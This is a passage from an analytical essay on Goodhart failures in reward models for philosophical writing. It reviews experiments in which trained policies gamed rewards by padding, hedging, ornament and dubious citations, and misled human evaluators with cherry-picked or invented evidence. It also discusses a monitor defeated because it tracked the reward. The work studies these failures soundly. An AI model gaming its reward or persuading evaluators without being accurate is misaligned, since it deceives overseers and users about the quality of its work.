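To see how soundness and fashion change together, suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to a draft's score for each unit of perceived soundness and 0.4 for each unit of fashion. It would learn these weights from experts who care only about soundness if it perceived soundness poorly. The starting model writes many drafts in answer to one question. Across these drafts, soundness and fashion each follow a bell curve with a variance of one. Perceived soundness is true soundness plus an independent error with a variance of three.

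With a penalty weight of 0.2, optimization multiplies the probability of each draft by exp(reward / 0.2), which is

exp(perceived soundness + 2 × fashion)

Reweighting a bell curve in this way moves its average and leaves its spread unchanged. The average of each feature rises by its covariance with the expression in the brackets. If c is the correlation between soundness and fashion across the drafts, then

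rise in soundness = 1 + 2c

rise in fashion = 2 + c

When c is zero, the policy's answers rise by 1.0 in soundness and 2.0 in fashion, so a reward that partly tracks fashion doesn't have to reduce insight.

Average perceived soundness rises by 4.0, but only a quarter of that is real. The other 3.0 is error, because drafts whose arguments look better than they are score well. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018, call this regressional Goodhart. Whenever a measure equals quality plus noise, selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise both follow bell curves, the real share of a score's rise equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance, here 1/(1 + 3).

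The reward model's weight on fashion is an example of causal Goodhart. Citations were correlated with good arguments because writers learned both in graduate school, but a policy can add a citation without improving its argument. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, so a reward model may score length, and the policy then learns to write longer answers that are no more informative.

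The main problem in this example is wasted optimization. At the policy's KL divergence of 4, a reward that measured soundness perfectly could have raised soundness by √(2 × 4), or about 2.8, the most that Aouad and colleagues' bound allows. The actual gain was about 1.0. A reward that gave fashion no weight but detected soundness just as poorly would have achieved about 1.4. Removing the fashion bonus would therefore recover only 0.4 of the missing 1.8, and the rest would require a reward model that evaluates arguments more accurately.

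The result depends heavily on c, which needn't match the correlation in the training data. The weights of 0.2 and 0.4 came from a correlation of 0.5 among writers of mixed ability. If the policy's drafts had the same correlation, soundness would rise by 2.0. But the drafts all come from one model answering one question, so they don't differ in their authors' education. They may differ mainly in how they use their length. A paragraph about the history of the debate leaves less room to answer an objection, which would make c negative.

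If c is −0.6, soundness falls by 0.2 and fashion still rises by 1.4. Soundness falls whenever c is below −0.5, the value at which 1 + 2c is zero. In general, this threshold is minus the weight on perceived soundness divided by the weight on fashion. If fashion had no more weight than perceived soundness, no correlation could make soundness fall in this model. Nobody seems to have measured c for philosophical writing.

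Suppose a panel of philosophers then rates the trained policy, giving one point per unit of soundness and half a point per unit of fashion. With c at −0.6, the average rating rises by half a point even though soundness has fallen, so the developer would conclude that training had worked.

The strength of the penalty doesn't affect the threshold. Halving the penalty weight to 0.1 doubles both changes but doesn't alter their direction. When c is zero, soundness rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, however far the policy moves. That corresponds to an α of 0.5 and a β of zero in Gao and colleagues' formulas. This linear model therefore can't produce a rise followed by a fall, so something else must have caused the peaks they observed.

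### What makes soundness fall

With a correlation of −0.6, soundness falls from the start because fashionable drafts displace sound ones. Whether this happens depends on which drafts the fashionable ones displace. The best illustration so far comes from robotics. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they instead rewarded the arm for completing the task, only successes clearly rose.

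Before training, most of the robot's attempts opened no drawer and scored low. Opening any drawer scored higher, so training replaced these attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The reward model could seem accurate because it ranked a success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Similarly, if most of a policy's drafts are neither sound nor fashionable, training could replace them with some that are sound and others that are merely fashionable. A developer who tracked only the number of sound answers would see steady improvement.

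In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Stacking the wrong cube mostly took the place of stacking the right one. In one of three arrangements, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they disappeared. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results from the scores of the untrained robot's attempts. They propose a general check before training, which is to collect the starting policy's outputs, label them, and see whether the bad kind scores higher on average than the outputs it would replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. Simulators can label a wrong drawer automatically, but for philosophy somebody would have to judge which drafts are fashionable and unsound, though only for one batch.

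A developer who could detect fashion reliably could also stop it from growing. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps a trait at its original level, which is to subtract a penalty for the trait from the reward. In the example with a correlation of −0.6, an extension of their method gives a penalty of 0.28 per unit of fashion. This would keep fashion where it started and raise soundness by 0.64 instead of lowering it by 0.2. But the detector would have to distinguish a needless citation of Parfit from a useful one, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit a detector's mistakes.

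Soundness can also rise and then fall if fashion is harmless in ordinary amounts and harmful in large ones. This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes texts beyond the range where the measure tracked quality. For example, an answer may be unharmed by one citation but have no room for its argument after ten. Suppose c is zero, but an answer's soundness falls by 0.1 units times the square of the answer's distance from the usual amount of ornament, and the reward doesn't reflect the loss.

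| Penalty weight | Rise in fashion | Change in soundness without the loss | Change in soundness with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −2.4 |

The last row extends the bell curve far beyond any real set of drafts. As a function of distance d, the change in soundness, including the loss, is d(0.5 − 0.1d), the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n. It peaks at d = 2.5, where soundness has risen by about 0.63. The match doesn't show that ornament caused their curves, but they think extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible for the decline after the peak.

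New comparisons are a natural remedy for this failure, because experts see the overdecorated answers and can reject them. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each. Gao and colleagues calculate that reinforcement learning would then gain an extra βd log k, if α and β stay the same throughout and the distances add up. Because this gain depends on β and not α, new comparisons should reduce extremal failures but not the losses from optimizing for noise in the reward. The remedy also depends on experts disliking the excess, since philosophers who enjoy a tenth citation as much as the first would approve it again.

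The reward model's errors can also be too extreme for the KL penalty to control. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. Suppose one draft in a million contains a phrase that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. A policy that uses the phrase in 1% of its answers and changes nothing else raises its average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and giving answers no better than it does.

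A search of two open reward models found little sign of token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring sequences scored only slightly above normal text and were extraordinarily unlikely. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search couldn't cover every possible text, and later reward models may behave differently.

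Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is itself light-tailed with no upper bound. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality weren't independent in those experiments. Perhaps the features that earned undeserved reward also made the answers worse, as ornament does in the table above.

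Even errors that average out to zero at every level of quality can be harmful. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but scores some ordinary answers too high and others too low. Under strong enough selection, nearly all the top-scoring answers are ordinary ones whose scores are far too high. A philosophical reward model might behave like this if it scored the classic arguments and the classic blunders accurately but everything in between unreliably.

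The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, requires a policy that manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for this, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Suppose a policy infers that the reward model checks whether each premise is plausible but not whether words keep the same meaning throughout. It could then argue that whatever makes things worse for someone harms her, that breaking a promise to a dead woman makes things worse for her because it defeats her wishes, and that breaking it therefore harms her. "Worse for someone" means a worse experience in the first premise and a defeated wish in the second. Each premise is plausible on its own, and the policy could write such an argument for almost any conclusion.

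## Training experiments that produced the look of expertise

The reward in the calculations about drafts gave fashion twice the weight of perceived soundness. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on a reward that gave soundness no weight.

Sahoo and Shenk asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, yes-or-no legal questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The reward was a weighted sum of three features: citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). They measured each feature in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, capped at three. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training algorithm made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

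| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

The trained model mostly stopped giving a verdict. On one question about a contract clause, the untrained model replied only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about the clause, explained that the principle behind it is widely accepted in contract law, and never answered yes or no.

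The verdicts may be missing because of a length limit, though their absence looks like an extreme case of strategic hedging. The model could write at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and was instructed to put the verdict last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, and by the end of training the answers filled all 256 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish truncation from a learned preference for not committing. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would probably settle this, but they left that to future work.

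They also prove that never giving a verdict is an optimal policy under this reward. The proof assumes that a text can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without a verdict, so a long text scores the same either way. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages verdicts. A policy that never gives one scores strictly higher only than policies that sometimes give short answers.

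It's also unclear whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. When it gave a verdict, its accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 65.7% after, but the second figure is based on only about 35 verdicts. On a separate set of 84 questions, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but it answered only five after training. The model was barely better than chance before training, so it had little legal reasoning to lose.

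### The cheapest cue and a monitor that failed

Length had the smallest weight in the reward but changed the most, by 1.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for jargon and 0.56 for citations. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers always differed in length, but only about one in 18 cited anything, so optimization had few citations to select. A model trained to write philosophy might similarly start by changing whichever cue already varies across its drafts, even if philosophers care more about another cue.

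The citations that did appear were hard to check. Sahoo and Shenk's program found 12 case names in the answers to the 84 questions, and all of them passed an automatic test of whether they looked real. The most frequent, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 Supreme Court case. The program had shortened some names, so not every odd one is invented, and only a search of a case database can identify the real cases. A developer could check philosophical citations the same way. The search would show that Feinberg wrote about harming the dead, but not whether his work supports the premise that cites him.

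Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect answers that only look lawyerly. They computed it from the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that a monitor has to be independent of the reward it monitors. Philosophers who check a policy trained on other philosophers' choices may not be independent in this way, because they may favor the same cues.

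The experiment used one model, one choice of weights and one random seed. More importantly for philosophy, the researchers wrote the reward themselves, so the experiment can't show that a reward model would learn a similar one from lawyers, who would presumably reject a legal opinion without a conclusion. It does show how quickly a policy can deteriorate when a reward completely ignores quality. With OpenAI's partly accurate proxies, quality rose before it fell. In the legal experiment, accuracy on the 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

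### Persuading people who can't check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a failure that people wouldn't notice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions about stories around 5,000 tokens long. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Several readers without a time limit had already determined which answer was correct.

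Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one fitted to people's ratings of arguments about such stories and the other to the choices of ordinary chatbot users. In a third experiment, they rewarded a different model for writing computer programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that the human evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

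The team then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of the judges knew which outputs came from a trained model.

| Task | Reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after |
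|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories | Chatbot users' choices | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three experiments. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. When the untrained and trained models both chose the wrong answer, evaluators accepted the untrained model's answer 41.0% of the time and the trained model's 65.1%.

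According to the evaluators' comments, the trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, gave consistent but false accounts, and made subtle mistakes about causes. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a method that searches a model's internal activity for signs of a fault. It had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here.

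Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument they were shown. A philosopher with ten minutes to check an argument that needs half an hour is in a similar position, although she is much better trained to find the weak step.

### The re-analysis

These results depend on training details that the original paper didn't mention. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the effect.

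The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could only guess which answer was right from how the argument sounded. The policy was given only the beginning of each story, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it rated about 87% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

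Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used chatbot users' choices. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward rose, the opposite of the original result.

They also tried shortening the stories again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original policy couldn't learn the right answers, but the decline in its accuracy must also have depended on the older model or on the order of answering and reasoning. The team lacked the computing budget to find out which.

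Wen and colleagues stand by their interpretation. They reply that popular training software often shortens texts, and that developers with less money than the leading companies may have to accept this. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier research that inspired this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second model arguing the opposite side.

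The critics seem right that the story experiments don't show what ordinary preference training does, because a competent developer who wanted correct answers would let the reward model see the story. But the critics didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the original trained models still stands. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

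A reward model that reads a philosophical essay has the whole argument in front of it, but if it can't follow the argument, it may do little better than one that never saw the story. The original experiment suggests that a policy trained with such a reward model can learn to persuade people without becoming more accurate. The corrected experiment suggests that if the reward model can recognise correct answers, training may raise accuracy even when persuasive writing also earns reward. Training on philosophy could resemble either result, depending mostly on how well reward models can follow arguments.

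### A rubric that worked until step 240

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a reward that tracked quality for a while. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o mini, a cheap language model, marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met.

Every 20 steps, the team tested the policy on a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much to use, graded the answers. Sonnet's score served as the gold reward.

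Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. The same pattern was stronger on science questions, where Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

The answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy can satisfy these on any topic by starting every answer with a tidy summary. GPT-4o mini's mistakes almost all favoured the policy, since it hardly ever rejected a criterion that Sonnet accepted. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, which may have cut some short, as in the legal experiment.

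The remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, which Yang and colleagues call rubric dropout. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and GPT-4o mini's verdicts on, say, half the criteria determine all 16 rewards. When the question comes up again, the rewards depend on a different half.

Suppose two answers each score four points above the group's average on the full rubric. The first earned all four points on one heavily weighted criterion by including a tidy summary. The second earned one point on each of four criteria by giving better medical advice. If dropout gives each criterion an even chance of counting, both answers average a two-point advantage. But the first answer's advantage is either four or zero, whereas the second's is between one and three about 88% of the time. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on a single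 trick, which should slow down learning of the trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped training at the peak would do better than one who used dropout and kept going. So dropout is most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is, which will usually be the case when they train a model on philosophy.

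Dropout raised scores most on the criteria that take some work to meet. On science questions, it raised the share of criteria about comparisons that answers met late in training from 41.9% to 55.9%. A comparable criterion in a philosophical rubric might be whether an answer deals with the strongest objection rather than just mentioning one. But dropping half the criteria didn't raise the late medical score at all for the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

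Duplicate criteria weaken the remedy, because if three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, which raised the gold scores further. A philosophical rubric could easily have the same problem. It might have separate criteria for engaging with the literature, citing relevant work and placing the answer in the current debate, and one paragraph of famous names could satisfy all three.

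Dropout also doesn't change how the judge grades. If GPT-4o mini gives credit for professional-sounding prose under every criterion, the policy earns the same bonus whichever criteria count. The experiment would miss any bias that Sonnet shares with GPT-4o mini, because no doctor graded the policy's answers. A constant bias in Sonnet's grading couldn't have made its score fall while GPT-4o mini's rose, but Yang and colleagues can't completely rule out that Sonnet's errors changed as the answers did.

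### Learning what a community cites

*Rubric Dropout* used a second assessment of quality, but *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a community's approval both to train its models and to evaluate them. The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and it measures impact by expected citations.

Researchers built 720,341 pairs of papers from the arXiv, an online archive where scientists post their work. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the difference was at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Training rewarded correct predictions.

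The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training, reached 81.6%. Random guessing would score about 25% rather than 50%, because an answer counted only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders. However, the test pairs had larger citation gaps than the training pairs, which makes them easier.

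The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and a similar time, which matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations and papers in some fields get far more citations than papers in others. But two papers from the same subfield and month can still differ in how popular their topic is, how famous their authors are and how persuasive their abstracts are. Pairing by subfield and date also doesn't balance the dataset across fields, and about 83% of the pairs came from physics.

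Tong and colleagues tested some of these alternatives. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another 245 pairs, the two abstracts were close in meaning according to a language model. Training still improved accuracy on both sets, by between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points for the two judges they compared, so an author's fame or a broad difference in topic can't be the whole explanation. Fashion could still be part of it, because one professor can write both fashionable and unfashionable papers, and two papers on nearly the same topic can frame it very differently.

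The judge also transferred to other measures. It picked the paper with the better review scores at a machine learning conference 88.5% of the time, though these pairs mostly matched papers that reviewers loved with papers they hated. This is perhaps the best evidence that it learned something about merit, because reviewers write their reports before a paper has had much time to collect citations. But the judge also picked the paper that got more online attention 86.3% of the time, and Tong and colleagues note that attention isn't quality. Both good papers and papers on exciting topics may attract citations, high review scores and attention.

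In one example, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasoning included the claim that such algorithms stay useful for longer, which is a reason to think the paper has merit. It also included "citation momentum", which is a reason to expect citations whether or not the paper deserves them. Both kinds of reasoning earned the same reward as long as the prediction was correct.

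Tong and colleagues treat citations as the kind of joint verdict Hume described, but anyone who publishes can add to a citation count, not only Hume's true judges. Scientists also cite papers for many reasons besides admiration, and philosophers often cite a paper to refute it.

### Research ideas without a gold reward

Tong and colleagues then used a judge as a reward model, choosing a smaller one with 4 billion parameters and an accuracy of 77.3%. A policy read the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposed eight follow-up ideas. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

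The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter policy using a small judge as the reward model. The judge had learned from 720,341 citation comparisons. After training, the policy's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers used an untrained version of the judge instead, the policy still won 73.0% of the time. The citation data therefore accounts for only 8.5 of the 31.5 points above an even split.

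Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the winning idea by majority vote. The researchers asked them which idea would get more citations if both were published at the same time, nearly the same question the judge was trained on. The panel was right on 84.4% of the pairs of real papers, but that doesn't guarantee that it can judge ideas a policy has optimized to win such comparisons. The robot's reward model also seemed accurate until it had to distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

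The same three models, again acting as judges, also supplied the competing ideas. The trained policy's ideas won 54.2% of comparisons against theirs on average, up from 30.3% before training. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no scientist rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. The ideas may well have improved, but this evaluation would probably have shown the same rise if they had become trendier and less sound.

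A developer could train a similar judge for philosophy on existing citation counts, without paying philosophers or spending years collecting expert comparisons, but the judge would then depend directly on what is popular. Citations from the few years after Russell's "On Denoting" would have given a judge little basis for ranking it above the articles on idealism published around the same time, while citations from a century later would have given it plenty. Tong and colleagues mention delayed recognition as a limitation of their own data. Their judge did well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, but philosophical fashions usually last longer than a year.

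### No training run on philosophers' ratings

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses philosophers' ratings as the reward for training a language model to write philosophy. The judge trained on Emery Cooper's ratings of critiques comes closest, but it is a reward model with no policy trained against it.

The four experiments leave out different parts of the process. Tong and colleagues based their reward on scientists' citations, but no specialist evaluated the ideas. Wen and colleagues had people evaluate the result, but those judging the stories weren't experts in the subjects of the arguments. The legal and medical experiments had no human raters during or after training. It is therefore still unknown whether philosophers would be fooled by a policy trained on their own field's preferences.

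Researchers also detected declines in quality only when they had an answer key or a stronger model they trusted. Wen and colleagues could count the evaluators' mistakes because they knew which answers were correct. Anyone who repeated their study with philosophical arguments would have only the approval ratings.

The models were also small and much weaker than the best models of 2026. The largest policy in the four experiments had 30 billion parameters. A stronger reward model should rely less on style, but a stronger policy should be better at finding the reward model's remaining weaknesses. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

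## Testing the reward model by rewriting arguments and inspecting its scores

A developer can test a reward model on philosophy without knowing the answer to any philosophical question. An essay's reward should stay about the same if she rewrites it in plainer words without changing its argument, and should fall if she keeps the style but breaks the argument.

The fashion premium is the average reward that essays lose when a tester removes their fashion cues. The flaw penalty is the average reward they lose when the tester adds a real error to the argument. A good reward model has a fashion premium near zero and a large flaw penalty. Nobody appears to have published either number for a reward model trained on philosophers' choices.

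### Editing the style and breaking the argument

To measure how much fashionable style raises the reward, an editor replaces needless technical terms with plain words, deletes citations that support no premise, and cuts hedges that the evidence doesn't call for. Making these edits one at a time lets the developer see which cue affects the score. She can also replace "Parfit" with an invented name instead of deleting it. The sentence keeps its structure and length, so any loss of reward must come from the name. Hedges need the most care, since cutting "perhaps" strengthens the claim.

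To measure the penalty, the editor needs errors that leave the style alone. Here is a short argument that she could break:

> Nobody deserves blame for what she couldn't have avoided. The sleepwalker couldn't have avoided breaking the vase. So she doesn't deserve blame for breaking it.

| Planted flaw | Change to the text | Why it is a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | The second sentence becomes "Her bad-tempered brother couldn't have avoided smashing the other vase", and the conclusion excuses him. | "Couldn't have avoided" now means only that he would have found it hard. |
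| Missing premise | The second sentence disappears. | She may have known that she sleepwalks and left the vase by her bed. |
| Invalid step | The second sentence becomes "Her brother could have avoided breaking the other vase", and the conclusion blames him. | The first sentence tells us when people don't deserve blame, not when they do. |

Deleting a premise creates a flaw only if a reasonable reader might reject the premise. Philosophers often leave out obvious premises, and stating them all would make their essays unreadable.

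### An invented example with 100 essays

Suppose the developer collects 100 essays that are both fashionable and sound, and makes two altered copies of each.

| Version | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 |
| Plain style, same argument | 1.2 |
| Fashionable style, broken argument | 1.7 |

The fashion premium is 0.8 and the flaw penalty is 0.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that experts would prefer the original to the plain copy 69% of the time, although both make the same argument, and to the broken copy only 57% of the time. If the differences have a standard deviation of one across the essays, each average has a margin of error of about 0.2, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

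The broken essays also score 0.5 higher than the plain, sound ones, so this reward model would usually rank a bad argument in fashionable prose above a good argument in plain prose.

The premium and the penalty both depend on how much the editor changed, so a premium more than twice the penalty doesn't mean the model weights fashion more than twice as heavily as soundness. She may have removed a dozen citations from each essay and broken only a minor step. A premium clearly above zero is a fault however small the penalty is, but whether a penalty of 0.3 is too small depends on how serious the errors are. To judge that, the developer could show some of the pairs to experts. If they picked the sound version 90 times out of 100, the penalty should have been about 2.2.

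A fourth version, with the broken argument in plain prose, would show whether the model penalizes errors less when the prose is fashionable. If these essays average 0.9, an error lowers the score by 0.3 in either style. The developer could then remove the bias by subtracting 0.8 from the reward of every fashionable essay, though the model would still be weak at judging arguments. If they average 0.4, an error lowers the score by 0.8 in plain prose but only 0.3 in fashionable prose, and after the same subtraction the model would still overlook errors in fashionable essays.

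The two numbers also give a rough forecast of what optimization would do. Suppose the starting policy writes all four versions equally often, an error lowers the score by 0.3 in either style, and the penalty weight is 0.2. The optimal policy would then write in the fashionable style 98% of the time and argue soundly 82% of the time, up from 50% for each before training. The other 18% of its arguments would still be flawed, whereas almost none would be if an error lowered the score by 2.2.

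### Rewriting twice

Removing jargon from an argument usually changes something else too. A language model told to replace only the technical terms may also correct typos or shorten sentences, and those edits may affect the reward.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves much of this problem by rewriting every text twice. A language model changes the feature being tested, then changes it back. The researchers compare the two rewrites' scores and ignore the original's. Because the language model produced both rewrites, any changes it makes to every text should cancel out.

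The researchers tested the method by measuring how beginning a film review with a vowel affected the reward, an effect they were confident should be about zero. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, but the score rose because GPT-4o had corrected the typos. Across the whole set, the estimate from comparing originals with first rewrites got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from comparing the two rewrites stayed near zero.

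In the invented example, suppose philosophers wrote the originals and a language model wrote the altered copies, and that the model's polish raised each copy's score by 0.3. Without the polish, the plain copies would have averaged 0.9 and the broken ones 1.4, so the true premium is 1.1 and the true penalty is 0.6. The developer could find both by having the same language model put the jargon back into the plain copies and repair the broken ones, which would raise the average of either set to 2.3. The gap of 0.5 between the broken, fashionable essays and the sound, plain ones was already correct, because the language model had rewritten both.

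Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if two conditions hold. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the text has the feature.

Philosophical jargon may well violate the first condition. To replace "grounds" with plain words, the rewriter has to decide what the author meant by it, which may clear up an ambiguity. Putting "grounds" back may bring the ambiguity back. The plain version would then have the better argument, and the estimate would understate the premium. The rewriter also can't know which citations to restore once they are gone, so the developer should keep a list or swap the names with an ordinary program.

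Reber and colleagues found that removing a feature from texts that have it can change the reward by a substantially different amount than adding it to texts that lack it. The fashion premium measures the effect of removal, so a developer who wants to know what a policy would gain by learning to cite Parfit should also test adding the citation to plain essays.

When the researchers tested several leading reward models, comparing long answers with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. They conclude that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method. A developer who only compared essays with and without citations could similarly overestimate the effect of citations, because authors who cite a lot may also argue better.

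### Certifying the rewrites

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so somebody has to judge it. They found this fairly easy for film reviews, but with philosophy it takes most of the effort. GPT-4o rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about $60. A philosopher who spent half an hour on each of the four versions of 100 essays would need 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, which is still far less than the eight years needed for 100,000 comparisons.

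Two philosophers who haven't seen the scores could list each version's premises, steps and conclusion. If the lists for the original and the plain version match, the rewrite preserved the argument. The philosophers should also agree on which step fails in a broken version.

They don't have to agree about blame to do this. Even a philosopher who rejects the first premise about the sleepwalker can see that it doesn't imply that the sleepwalker's brother is guilty.

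But certifiers can share the raters' tastes. A metaphysician who thinks that talk of grounding is indispensable may refuse to certify any version without it. If the developer discards those essays, she removes the cases where attachment to a framing is strongest, and the measured premium may be too low. She should at least report how many essays she discarded and ask a philosopher from another school to look at them.

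Local checks are also a weak test of insight, because an essay can be valid at every step and still reach a trivial conclusion or leave out the best objection. The developer could delete the paragraph containing an essay's best idea and measure how much the reward drops, but philosophers would often disagree about which paragraph that is.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to detect than one the author made by accident. The rest of the essay was written to fit the original argument, so a later paragraph may refer to a premise that the edit removed. If a language model plants the flaws, they may also be of kinds that language models easily detect.

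A reward model that hardly penalises planted flaws will probably do no better on natural ones, but a large penalty for planted flaws is only weak evidence that it also penalises natural ones.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of datasets of long answers in medicine, mathematics and other subjects, with errors that experts have validated. Models made some of these errors while answering naturally, including all the errors in one medical dataset. When the collection appeared, leading models could already match or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. But a reward model is often much smaller than those models, and detecting an error on request is different from giving a lower score because of it.

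The collection also shows that the location of an error can be ambiguous even to someone who has both the correct and the flawed answer. For example, an argument's second and fifth sentences might contradict each other, and either could be the mistake. The flaw penalty avoids some of this difficulty because the developer only needs to know which version is worse.

For natural errors in philosophy, she could use pairs like the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, which look alike but differ greatly in soundness. But such pairs are rare.

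### Reward models under harmless changes

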